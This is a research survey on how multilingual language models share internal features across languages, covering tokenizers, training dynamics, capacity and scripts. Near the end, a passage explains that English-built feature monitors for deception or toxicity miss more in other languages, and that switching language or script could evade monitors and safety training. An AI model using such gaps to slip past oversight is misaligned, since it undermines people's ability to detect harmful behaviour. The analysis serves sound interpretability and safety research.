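The training text itself seems to contribute to the similarity between languages' features. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compares separately trained monolingual models. The researchers used translated sentences to find a rotation that maps an English model's activations onto a German model's. They then took an activation from the English model as it named a capital city, rotated it and copied it into the German model, which in most cases switched to the English model's answer. The two models had apparently represented information in similar ways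 because the two languages describe the same world.

The rotation was necessary, though, because separate models use different directions for the same thing. A model trained on several languages can use the same direction for all of them without a rotation. Training on the languages together may therefore explain why they share features, while the content of the text explains why their representations have a similar structure even in separate models. A model's limited capacity might encourage this sharing of features.

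Researchers could test the architectural claim better by training models with other designs, such as recurrent networks, on the same mixtures, and by training transformers of several depths on identical text.

### Late features that set the output language

After the shared middle layers, the model has to produce words in the right language. Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in the late layers that are active on 50–100% of the tokens in one language. The tokens on which they are inactive are mostly at the beginning of a text, where a few words may not be enough to distinguish French, English and German. Early features and the tokens themselves predict the strength of these late features, so the model seems to pass along information about the language from the start.

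To test what the late features do, the researchers set one language's features to zero and added another's, at the strengths those features have on the translated prompt. This made the answer in the new language much more likely, but the researchers usually had to change additional features or try several strengths to make it the model's first choice. The late features therefore influence the output language but don't control it alone.

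In models where English was dominant, it had fewer of these very frequent features than other languages. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English acts as a default, so the model needs a signal mainly when it should write in another language.

The researchers also report that language-specific features overlap more with English ones as the share of English grows. In the balanced model, about 77% of the features specific to another language were also English-specific, compared with 84% in the model trained on 90% English. Among the other four languages, the average overlap in the balanced model was 89%. The researchers interpret the increased overlap with English as the other languages converging on it.

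These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition. A feature counts as specific to a language if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to both French and English only if exactly half of its passages were in each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The published percentages must come from some other calculation.

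Surprisingly, in the model trained on 90% English, Chinese and Arabic overlap more (87%) than French and German (78%), although French and German are related and share an alphabet. The rise from 77% to 84% may reflect a real change, but because it is unclear what the percentages measure, the rise is weak evidence that English draws the other languages towards it.

### Why Arabic, Chinese and German lag behind

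The models perform better in some languages than in others, even when the languages share middle layers and have the same amount of training text. For example, on the prompt *The opposite of "men" is*, the models often failed in languages other than English. Where they failed, a group of features for men and women was missing or only weakly active, and the models tended to repeat "men". In Arabic, the group was missing from the graph for the model trained on 90% English but present in the graph for the model trained on 50% English.

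When the researchers added the missing group to the Arabic run, the model gave the right answer. This shows that the later layers can turn the group's output into the correct Arabic word. It is weaker evidence that the missing group caused the failure, because adding a strong signal for "women" would probably favour that answer whatever the cause. The researchers also tried strengths from 1 to 30 and weakened the features for copying "men" at the same time.

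Harrasse and colleagues trace part of the problem to the tokenizer. It divided its vocabulary fairly among the five languages, and by their test none lost much from sharing it. But the tokenizer builds tokens from character sequences that often occur together, and these match the structure of English words better than Arabic ones. English "reading" becomes "read" and "ing", which both mean something, while the Arabic *al-radar* ("the radar") becomes "al-r", "ad" and "ar".

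The tokenizer split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. About 89% of the Arabic fragments had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% in English. In Arabic, the first few layers therefore have to put words back together before the model can process their meaning. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connections from its tokens to the features for the answer (r = −0.82). This correlation is based on five languages and could easily have other causes.

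To see what a model lacks in its weaker languages, the researchers trained a base model further on Arabic, Chinese or German. They then updated the original CLT to fit the new model and compared each feature's direction before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, and in the last layer the changed features mostly made words of the target language more likely. Changes in the early layers improved word assembly in Arabic and German, but it got worse in Chinese.

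The word-assembly explanation therefore fits Arabic and German better than Chinese. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on memorisation in Chinese, but they don't test this directly. The late changes are also ambiguous, because any model trained further on German will become more likely to write German, whether or not that was its weakness. Training the same model further on English would have been a useful control.

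### Testing the tokenizer directly

*Alignment without Transfer* is the best available test of this explanation because it varied the tokenizer. It trained 39 models with about 1 billion parameters each, some on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. The tokenizers covered between 2 and 419 languages, and those covering fewer languages had more tokens for each.

Switching from the 419-language tokenizer to the 5-language one generally improved benchmark accuracy, by an average of 5.2 points in German and 2.3 in English. The answers to factual questions also became readable in earlier layers, as expected if the model needs less computation to assemble words. Part of the improvement comes from training on more text, since the 5-language tokenizer fits more text into the same number of tokens. But an advantage remained between models trained on equal amounts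 of text.

They also tested whether the languages stored facts in the same neurons. For each fact, they found the 100 most important neurons in each language, removed them and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. They subtracted the damage from removing neurons for a different fact, then calculated:

sharing = (damage from the other language's neurons − its control) ÷ (damage from the language's own neurons − its control)

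In an invented example, removing the Arabic neurons for a fact reduces the log-probability of the Arabic answer by 8, and removing the English ones reduces it by 5. If both controls are 4, the score is (5 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.25. From the 419-language tokenizer to the 2-language one, the actual score rose from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic and from 0.34 to 0.56 for French, but showed little systematic change for Chinese. The researchers suggest that Chinese gains less from a larger vocabulary because a fairly small set of characters covers most text.

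Models with more sharing did not benefit more from training on a second language. The researchers compared each bilingual model with a monolingual one trained on the same amount of target-language text. The effect of adding a second language barely depended on the tokenizer, with every average within half a percentage point of the overall mean. A better tokenizer improved performance and increased sharing, but the extra sharing probably did not cause the improvement. Each configuration had only one training run, and all the models were the same size.

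### How sharing develops during training

Saved copies of one model, called checkpoints, offer another kind of control, because the size, design and tokenizer stay the same throughout. They also create a problem for feature studies. A separate dictionary for each checkpoint would contain different features, and matching them up would be unreliable. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, the researchers solve this with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints:

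f = ReLU(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + b)

reconstruction of x₁ = V₁f + c₁ (and likewise for x₂ and x₃)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three checkpoints' activations on the same text, and f is a single list of feature strengths that all three share. Each checkpoint has its own directions, V, so a feature can have a large effect on one checkpoint's activations and almost none on another's.

The researchers trained a crosscoder with about 16,000 features on the middle layer of a BLOOM model with roughly 1 billion parameters, using checkpoints taken after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. They used the integrated-gradients method described earlier to estimate how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. For English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi, they listed the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint and counted how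 many each pair of languages shared.

Overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, dipped slightly among the four European languages at 55 billion, and was clearly higher at 341 billion, especially among those four. The model's accuracy on agreement was about the same at the last two checkpoints, so the later increase doesn't simply reflect better performance on the task.

To see which features were responsible, the researchers calculated each feature's effect at one checkpoint as a share of its total effect across all three. A feature that detects the main verb only in English had 78% of its effect at the first checkpoint. A feature for relative pronouns, such as "who" and the Spanish "que", had almost equal effects at all three. The researchers conclude that language-specific features gradually merge into multilingual ones. The pronoun feature suggests that the languages already shared some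 grammatical features at 6 billion tokens.

The late increase in overlap comes from features that matter mainly at the last checkpoint, at least seven of which appear in both the English and French lists. Two of them detect punctuation or brackets, and the researchers found no interpretation for the others. The uninterpreted features could represent something abstract that is hard to label, but they aren't evidence that English and French came to share more grammar.

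The same caution applies to Hindi, whose overlap with other languages comes mostly from punctuation features. Of the 18 features listed as important for Hindi, 16 respond only to Hindi, including features for possessives, negation and whether an action is complete. The other two also appear in the French list, but their function is unknown.

Hindi may share fewer features because its verbs agree in more complicated ways, sometimes with the object instead of the subject. Its different script and scarcity in the training text could also explain the difference, since Hindi made up only 2% of BLOOM's training text, compared with 15% for French. The crosscoder was trained on text with similar proportions, so its dictionary may represent Hindi poorly. Comparing models trained with 2% and 20% Hindi, each using a crosscoder trained on equal amounts of text in each language, would help separate the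 effect of scarcity from that of grammar.

Other studies of BLOOM, including the comparison of attention heads described earlier, also found that sharing grows during training. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) reports that the overlap between languages' neurons tended to rise but sometimes dropped sharply, particularly in smaller models. The dip at 55 billion tokens may be a drop of this kind, but three checkpoints are too few to trace it.

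*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* describes an experiment on the 500 neurons in BLOOM-560M that best detected a concept, such as "earthquake", in Spanish text. The researchers set these neurons to their typical values for that concept and had the model generate text with no other prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model mostly wrote about the concept in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it still wrote about the concept, but usually in English. By then, the neurons seem to have represented the concept but not the language.

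Sharing between languages can grow alongside language-specific parts. In Leino and Tiedemann's models, the correlation between English and Finnish activations began to rise within the first 5,000 of about 95,000 steps. The number of language-specific neurons fell quickly at first, then increased for the rest of training.

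## Explanations for why larger models might share more

The experiments on controlled mixtures mostly varied a model's data, tokenizer or training time, so they provide little evidence about why a larger model would share more features. It is also uncertain whether larger models do share more, since *Qwen-Scope* and some of Karne's results agree with Anthropic's report but other comparisons found little change. If they do, the reason might be that they form more abstract concepts, know the weaker languages better, have more layers, or train for longer or on different text. Limited capacity is the usual explanation for why models share features at all, but on its own it would lead smaller models to share more.

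### Limited capacity

Suppose a model has to represent 10,000 concepts in five languages. It needs 50,000 directions if each language has its own features, but if the languages share features it needs only 10,000, plus a few to identify the language. Superposition makes room for extra directions, but crowded directions interfere with one another, and sharing features reduces the crowding.

The same arithmetic shows how the pressure to share depends on size. If a model has room for K directions and uses one shared direction for each of s concepts, then:

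s + 5 × (10,000 − s) ≤ K

Suppose a model represents 10,000 concepts in each of five languages, and a concept takes one direction per language unless all five share one. With room for 20,000 directions, the model has to share at least 7,500 concepts. With 40,000 it has to share only 2,500, and with 50,000 it doesn't have to share any. A large model may still share concepts, but this argument gives less reason to expect it. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) reports that adding languages can make a small model worse at each of them, apparently because it runs out of capacity, and that larger models are less likely to reach that limit.

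The argument can be partly defended, because larger models usually train on more text and so have more to learn. If capacity and the number of concepts both double, to 40,000 directions and 20,000 concepts, the model still has to share at least 75% of its concepts. For that proportion to rise with size, the number of concepts would have to grow faster than capacity, which is possible but remains a conjecture.

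### Testing capacity by changing the size

*Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) tested the capacity argument directly. Dufter and Schütze trained small versions of BERT, the design behind mBERT, on 17,000 sentences from an English New Testament and on a copy in "Fake-English". The copy has the same words and grammar, but every token has a different number, so the model can't tell from the tokens that the two languages match. They then widened the model from 64 to 768 entries per activation.

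The score averages how well the model's activations match words and sentences to their translations, where 1 is perfect. Half of the runs below also used separate position embeddings for each language, which are the numbers that mark where a token stands in the text.

| | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages use the same position embeddings | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Each language has its own position embeddings | 0.30 | 0.01 |

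The wide model was less multilingual in both cases, in line with the capacity argument. In the first row, it did worse only at matching single words and matched sentences at least as well. The wide model also largely memorised its tiny training set, and Dufter and Schütze point out that it would be hard to build a model with that much spare capacity for 104 languages. The result shows that extra width can reduce sharing, but it probably doesn't show that this happens in a commercial model.

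Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, report a similar trend in much larger models, Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3 to 32 billion). They gave the models multiple-choice questions in many languages and converted the activations in intermediate layers directly into word probabilities. In the middle layers, the smaller models favoured the English wording of the answers, while the largest favoured the wording in the question's own language. They conclude that larger models have enough capacity to work in a separate space for each language.

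The two studies measured different things, so this finding may not contradict Anthropic's result. If a larger model adds a stronger "French" direction to a shared concept, its activation will be closer to French words even though the concept feature is the same. A larger model has also learned the French wording better, which would raise the probability it assigns to that wording. The finding is therefore only indirect evidence that larger models share fewer features.

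### Models that run short of space and still don't share

Limited capacity can encourage sharing only if training finds the shared solution. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) tested this by training models on up to eight copies of English, each with its own tokens. The models had six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, and trained on roughly 131 billion tokens. At every size, models trained on more copies made worse predictions at the end of training, so they were using capacity for duplicates.

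When matching tokens in different copies started with the same values, the models learned as efficiently as with a single copy, which shows that a shared solution existed. When the starting values were unrelated, training didn't find that solution, even in models that had no spare capacity.

Adding translations from one copy to another rarely helped. The models soon translated almost perfectly but still didn't pool what they had learned, except when there were many copies. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, translations helped only with eight copies, or with six and strong weight decay, a setting that penalises large parameter values. At 1 billion parameters and eight copies, translations helped only when they made up at least half of the text.

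There was some sharing between copies, though. In one example, a model with eight copies took five times as many steps to reach a given level of accuracy as a model with one copy. It had seen 5/8 as much text in each copy as the one-copy model needed, so it learned each copy about 1.6 times as efficiently as it would have learned that copy alone.

That agrees well with an earlier experiment by Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*. They compared the amount of text a single-language model would need with the amount the multilingual model actually saw in that language:

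token efficiency = tokens a single-language model needs for the same performance ÷ tokens seen in that language

A score above 1 means that the other languages help. The score was 0.89 with two equal copies of English and about 1.7 with ten. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that ten languages put enough pressure on capacity to make the model reuse its circuits. But when the text was split 90–10 between two copies, the rarer one scored 2.08, although the model had no more languages to fit in than with the equal split. Pressure on capacity may therefore contribute to sharing, but the mixture of text also matters.

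### Compression during training

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* hypothesises that a model first memorises each language separately, then runs short of space and merges what the languages have in common. The study looks for signs of this during the training of BLOOM models with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and of the researchers' own model with about 257 million.

The researchers first trained probes to identify the language of a text from the activations at a single token. In BLOOM-560M after 1,000 steps, the probes worked well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, their accuracy was only 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14, and recovered in the last layers. Training therefore made the language harder to identify in part of the network, which is consistent with the model discarding unnecessary detail there.

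They then searched for concept neurons, using automatically translated sentences that covered 200 word meanings. The growth in overlap between languages, described earlier, happened mainly in layers 10 to 17 and mostly by step 100,000.

This is good evidence that sharing grows during training, but weaker evidence that limited capacity causes it. The researchers treat shared neurons as a sign of compression, but a model could come to share neurons for other reasons, such as learning what words mean. To test whether capacity is the cause, they would have needed to vary it while keeping the training the same. BLOOM-7B1 has almost 13 times as many parameters as BLOOM-560M and showed the same trends. If limited capacity were the main cause, the larger model should have merged its languages later or less completely, but the study doesn't compare the two models on either point.

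### When facts carry over between languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) controlled the cause more closely by inventing both the languages and the facts. Each fact gives the city or year of a fictional person's birth or death. Each of the two "languages" is a set of sentence templates made of random tokens. They share names, cities and years but no template words.

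The researchers trained small models, typically with six layers and 2 million parameters, on thousands of these sentences. They stated some facts in both languages and the rest in only one. They then asked for facts either in the language the model had learned them in, using a new template, or in the other language. Models answered more than 99% of the same-language questions correctly, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. One model perfectly recalled years, but not cities, across languages, so sharing can differ between kinds of fact even within the same model.

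To see what separated the good models from the bad ones, Blum and colleagues compared activations just before the answer:

unification score = similarity between statements of a fact in different languages ÷ similarity between statements of that fact in one language

If the two similarities are 0.45 and 0.90, the score is 0.5. The score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy across languages. In models that transferred poorly, activations grouped by language more than by meaning early on, and the separation persisted. An untrained model also scores about 1 because it doesn't yet distinguish the languages. The score is therefore useful only once the model has learned the facts.

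Spanish texts mention Madrid more often than German texts do, so a model that hasn't yet learned where someone was born can predict the answer better by using the language of the text. Blum and colleagues varied how well the language predicts the answer by adding the same new facts to a dataset in two ways. One version made every city and year equally common in both languages, while the other widened the existing differences. Transfer was consistently worse in the second version, although the number of facts stated in both languages was the same.

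A model may be more likely to form separate representations for languages it can easily tell apart. When each word is one token, almost any word in a template identifies the language. Switching to a tokenizer that reads one character at a time, with all the templates in lower case, made the languages harder to recognise, and transfer improved. Putting one language's templates in capitals made the languages easy to tell apart again, and transfer got worse. The two character-level versions differ only in their capitals, so this is strong evidence for the explanation, at least in this setting.

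Models with a tenth or ten times the standard number of parameters behaved much the same, and neither ten times as many facts nor ten times as much training improved transfer. This counts against a simple rule that bigger models share more. But even the largest of these models had only about 20 million parameters, and the standard ones memorised their facts almost perfectly, so they probably had capacity to spare. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a model runs out of capacity, or when it has to learn real grammar and meaning.

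### Vocabulary overlap in real models

Languages with many tokens in common should be harder for a model to tell apart, so Blum and colleagues checked whether models also answer more consistently across such languages. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. For each language, they listed the tokens that appear in a set of translated sentences and calculated the overlap with English, using the same formula as for features. This overlap correlated with how consistently the models answered factual questions in that language and in English, with an average correlation of 0.69 and a range of 0.43 to 0.85 across models.

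A correlation of 0.69 accounts for just under half of the variation, and shared tokens may not explain all of that. Languages that share many tokens with English also tend to share its alphabet, many names and some of its grammar. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed the shared tokens but kept the grammar by replacing every character of the English training text with an unfamiliar one. They trained models on this text plus Spanish, Hindi or Russian, then taught them in the altered English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy in the second language was only 0.5 to 1.4 points lower than with ordinary English. Scrambling the word order reduced accuracy much more. Shared tokens may still matter more for recalling facts, because a name spelled the same in both languages can lead directly to the answer.

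In *Alignment without Transfer*, a tokenizer covering fewer languages led to more sharing. This also complicates the account, because such a tokenizer keeps more words whole, which should make each language easier to recognise. Perhaps seeing whole words increases sharing more than recognising the language early reduces it.

### More abstract concepts, or better knowledge of the weaker language

A larger model might learn regularities that a smaller one doesn't. For example, a small model could have separate features for the endings that mark the plural in English and German, while a large one has a single feature for "more than one". This would explain Anthropic's result, and it predicts that a larger model will share more even when a smaller one handles both languages equally well.

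Direct evidence is scarce. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) suggests that larger models make better use of a space shared by several languages, because in its tests the right answer to maths problems became prominent earlier in their layers. The link to shared abstractions is a conjecture, since this finding concerns only when the answer appears. Karne's results are weak evidence against it. If larger models had more abstract features in general, those features should also survive rewording better within English, but in the deepest layer Karne compared, the miss rate for reworded sentences didn't improve with size. However, that rate was already 10% or less, so it had little room to improve.

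Larger models could also share more because they have learned more of the weaker language, without any new kind of abstraction. Suppose a small model and a large one have both learned the same 10,000 concepts in English, but the small model has learned only 4,000 of them in Serbian and the large one 9,000. If both models share every concept they can, the overlap is 0.4 in the small model and 0.9 in the large one, even though they represent concepts in the same way.

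Larger models seem to gain more from other languages. *ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on one language helps or harms another. The benefit between languages that helped each other rose modestly with model size, while the harm between languages that interfered fell much more clearly. Schäfer and colleagues trained models with 11 to 303 million parameters on mixtures of French and English, and likewise found that the rarer language benefited more in a larger model.

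These measurements are of performance, so they can't show whether the larger models shared more features or just had enough room to keep the languages from interfering. Gidi and colleagues found that better accuracy in a language did not reliably make that language's agreement circuit more like those of other languages. This is a reason to doubt that a model always shares more between languages as it learns them better, although the study covered only attention heads and a single grammatical task.

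### More layers

Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones. A model with few layers may need them all to assemble words and produce output, leaving none in between for a stage that languages share. The contrast between the 4-layer and 12-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues fits this explanation, but those models were also trained on different text.

K and colleagues varied the design of their BERT models and found that transfer between languages depended on depth and the total number of parameters, but hardly on the number of attention heads. Depth also improved performance within a single language, so part of its effect on transfer may come from the model being better overall.

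Depth could also help reconcile the findings. Dufter and Schütze's two models had the same number of layers and differed only in width. Extra width may weaken the pressure to share while extra layers make sharing easier. The effect of size would then depend on whether the additional parameters go into width or layers. No published experiment seems to have tested this for features.

### Longer training or different data

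The evidence that training affects sharing is stronger than the evidence for any effect of size. The BLOOM studies are part of that evidence, and Dufter and Schütze also found that both of their models became more multilingual the longer they trained. This change came late, when the models' predictions had almost stopped improving, and it took longer in the wide model. *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?* (2020) found that mBERT also needs a large enough amount of text before its abilities carry over between languages.

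More training text can make representations of different languages more similar without any pressure on capacity, as happened with the separate monolingual models in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. Even models trained on very different amounts of text, 100 MB and 1,000 MB, were more similar on matching sentences than on mismatched ones.

Longer training doesn't improve every kind of sharing, however. In *Alignment without Transfer*, the similarity of activations kept developing throughout training, but the consistency of factual answers was mostly settled after 2 billion tokens. Consistency between languages with the same script reached about 0.75 to 0.80 and then barely changed. Between languages with different scripts, it rose by only another 0.04 to 0.07. Schäfer and colleagues found that, with English and French, the benefit to the rarer language shrank as training continued.

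### Experiments that would tell them apart

A series of models trained on identical text, like the one proposed earlier, would separate several of these explanations. They make different predictions about how the sharing of features would change:

| Explanation | Wider model, same depth | Deeper model, same number of parameters | Larger and smaller models with equal skill in the weaker language |
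|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Less sharing | Little change | Larger model shares less |
| More abstract concepts | More sharing | Uncertain | Larger model shares more |
| Better knowledge of the weaker language | More sharing, if knowledge improves | More sharing, if knowledge improves | No difference |
| More layers | Little change | More sharing | Deeper model shares more |
| Longer training or different data | No change | No change | No difference, if training is also equal |

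The capacity explanation needs a further test that changes the amount to learn while keeping the model the same. Blum and colleagues' invented facts would suit this test. Suppose a model can store 100,000 facts in one language. Researchers could teach one copy of it 40,000 facts in two languages, which would fit even if the model stored every fact twice. They could teach another copy 80,000 facts in both languages, which would fit only if it stored many of them once for both. They could also teach each copy a few extra facts in one language only, to test whether the knowledge carries over to the other.

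If limited capacity forces sharing, transfer should be better in the model with 80,000 facts and worse again in a model twice as large. If the 80,000-fact model instead loses some facts while still storing others twice, as Howe and Wingate's results suggest it might, then limited capacity alone does not force sharing.

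## Where sharing weakens or fails

A model can share a feature between some languages and still fail to use it in another. Suppose a model has one feature for floods that works in English and Russian, but the model answers a Serbian question about a flood badly. At least three failures could cause this.

| Failure | What happens on the Serbian text | How to test for it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
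| No shared feature | Serbian words for floods activate separate features, or none | Search for flood features using Serbian text | Use the Serbian features as well |
| Weak activation | The shared feature receives some input but stays below its threshold | Compare the input with the threshold | Lower the threshold for Serbian |
| No connection to the output | The feature is as active as in English, but later layers don't use it | Trace which heads and features read from it | Retrain those heads |

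Most studies record only whether a feature is active or whether an answer is right, so their results are often consistent with more than one of these failures.

### The same language in another script

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) automatically converted text in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Japanese to Latin letters. This changes the script but not the words or grammar. They then applied SAE-LAPE separately to the original and converted text. Andrylie and colleagues had used this method to find features that are active almost constantly in a language.

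In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the features for native and romanised text was mostly below 0.3, and romanised text shared almost none of these features with English. Shuffling the words in each sentence, which disrupts the grammar but keeps the script, left an overlap of about 0.6. These features therefore seem to depend more on a text's characters than on its grammar.

Script had a smaller effect in Serbian, where the overlap between the Latin and Cyrillic versions was 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B. Verma and colleagues report an overlap of about 0.25 between native and romanised text in Llama-3-8B, the closest comparison.

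The two studies count different features, which probably explains much of the gap. SAE-LAPE selects only very frequent features, so it leaves out those for particular concepts, such as floods or airports. A feature that is active in nearly every Hindi text may just respond to Hindi letters, in which case it would probably be inactive in romanised text. SAE-LAPE's cut-off at 10% of tokens can also exaggerate differences, because a feature active on 11% of native-script tokens and 9% of romanised ones would appear only on the native-script list. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model represents concepts separately in each script.

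Another likely reason is that models are less familiar with the romanised text. Serbian speakers write in both scripts, whereas romanised text of this kind is rare in training data, as Karne points out. People do type Hindi in Latin letters, but they usually spell it less consistently than an automatic tool does.

Verma and colleagues argue that rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models can translate romanised text into English. The researchers scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference translation.

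| Source language | Llama 3.2 1B, native | Llama 3.2 1B, romanised | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The argument works well for Russian, which Llama-3-8B translates almost as well from Latin letters as from Cyrillic, but not for Japanese, where the model seems to understand little of the romanised text. The overlap between scripts also rose from about 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.25 in the 8B model as translation improved, as expected if familiarity matters. This increase is also slight evidence that larger models share more between scripts, although these two models differ in training as well as size.

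The Russian result also suggests that two scripts can activate different language features and still lead to the same meaning. An experiment on Llama 3.2 1B supports this separation between language and meaning. When researchers set the neurons they had associated with Hindi only in its native script to their average values on English text, the model often stopped writing Hindi and continued in English. Doing the same to the neurons associated with Hindi in both scripts had little effect. The script-specific neurons therefore seem to help set the output language.

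### Features that miss Serbian

Karne's miss rates for the Gemma 3 models show whether concept features also fail. A miss rate is how often features active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase are inactive on another version of the sentence. The table gives the rates for Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer model, using features labeled by Claude. Each layer has between 1,072 and 2,236 feature-sentence pairs.

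| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

Averaged over the two scripts, the features miss 21% of Serbian cases at layer 16 and 30% at layer 53, while the rate for reworded English falls from 15% to 7%. The features still miss Serbian cases far less often than they are inactive on unrelated sentences, which was 77–96% of the time.

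Some of the gap between English and Serbian comes from this choice of features, since none had to pass a test in Serbian. Karne therefore treats the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used to select the features. At layer 53, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.23 to 1.48, so the disadvantage for Cyrillic is unlikely to be due to chance. With the four layers combined, the disadvantage also appeared in every topic, from science to travel.

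The order of the miss rates matches how common each kind of text probably is in training data. English is the main language of about 40–45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian of 6–7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%. One estimate puts Serbian web text at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. This is a correlation across four kinds of text. Serbian's close relationship to Russian may also have lowered its miss rates, so features chosen in English and Russian might miss more in an equally rare language that resembles neither.

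Individual cases suggest that weak activation often causes these misses. A feature labelled "musical instruments" was active on a sentence about moving a violin bow in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The model can evidently activate this feature from Serbian. Conversely, a feature labelled "banking and financial institutions" was active on a sentence about a bank in Serbian Cyrillic but not in Serbian Latin.

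The experiment records only whether a feature passed its threshold, not how close the inactive features came. A drop of about 40% would switch off a typical active feature at layer 31. Publishing the values below the threshold would show whether most misses were close to it.

A miss can also occur when the model processed the sentence correctly, because a related, more general feature may have been active instead. Karne checked only the final token, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss.

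### Why labels hide the problem

A person who looks up a feature usually sees only a short label based on the passages that activate it most strongly. If those passages are mostly English, the label can describe them well without indicating that the feature is unreliable in Serbian.

A system that labels features from their strongest passages may use little text in a less common language, even if the features are equally strong in every language. Suppose it uses the 20 strongest passages for each feature, drawn from text that is about 0.25% Serbian, the same share as the web. On average, one Serbian passage would appear for every 20 features labelled. If Serbian activates features more weakly, even fewer would appear.

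Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence at least partly contained the labelled concept in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiating with prisoners. In cases like this, the feature probably responds to something broader than its label, so its inactivity on the Serbian version doesn't show that the model missed the labelled concept. The miss rates measure how consistently a feature behaves across versions of a sentence, and they probably overstate how often it misses the labelled concept.

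Karne suggests choosing the example passages from several languages and marking features that behave inconsistently on equivalent texts.

### Toxic text in 13 languages

Labels matter less if researchers choose features by testing them directly on the kind of text they want to detect. The Qwen team chose the toxicity features in *Qwen-Scope* this way. For each language, the team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to score every feature:

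score = share of toxic texts on which the feature is active − share of clean texts on which it is active

A feature that is active on 70% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.65. The team took the highest-scoring features at each layer and classified a new text as toxic if any of them was active on any token. This method needs no further training, and a person can see which feature and token led to each decision.

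The lists of top toxicity features overlapped most between related languages, especially European ones, and much less between distant languages. Features found in English also worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Sharing is therefore weakest in some of the languages where a developer is least likely to notice that a toxicity detector has failed.

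Half of the 1,000 test texts in each language are toxic, so a detector that flags everything gets an F1 score of 0.67. A score of 0.70 would therefore be only slightly better than flagging everything, while the English detectors scored above 0.90. The published transfer scores use the best layer for each test language, which a developer couldn't identify without labelled text in that language.

Poor transfer could come from more than one of the three failures. The model might have separate toxicity features for Amharic, or Amharic text might activate the English ones too weakly. What counts as toxic may also differ, since an insult in one culture can be harmless in another and annotators in each language may apply different standards. Measuring how strongly translated insults activate the English features would help distinguish these explanations.

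### Monitoring with features found in English

A developer might monitor a model's internal features for signs of deception or dangerous requests. The results for Serbian and toxicity suggest that a monitor built and tested in English could seem reliable but miss much more in other languages. If a monitor's feature behaved like Karne's average feature at layer 53, it would miss about 7% of reworded English sentences and 35% of Serbian Cyrillic ones. Those features concerned ordinary topics, so the rates for deception could be higher or lower.

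Monitoring several features helps only if they fail on different texts. If five features each missed 35% of cases independently, all five would miss the same text about 0.5% of the time. But they are likely to fail together if the model processes the whole language poorly. The toxicity detectors used up to ten features and still transferred poorly to Amharic.

Someone could also change language or script to avoid a monitor. Verma and colleagues suggest that differences in script may partly explain why safety training sometimes fails when a user switches language, though they didn't test this.

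Finding features separately in each language may not take much labelled data. In *Qwen-Scope*, a tenth of the labelled texts gave about 99% of the original classification performance, averaged over the 13 languages. Combining features from several layers tended to help most in the harder languages. Collecting a few hundred examples in each language is realistic for a common topic like toxicity, but harder for rare behaviour such as deception, where even English examples may be scarce.

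### A question that takes two steps

A feature can also be shared and active without leading to the right answer. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bridging the Language Gap* with questions that require two facts. For example, to name the capital of the country where the actor Anna Faris is a citizen, the model has to get from Faris to the United States and then to Washington. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian.

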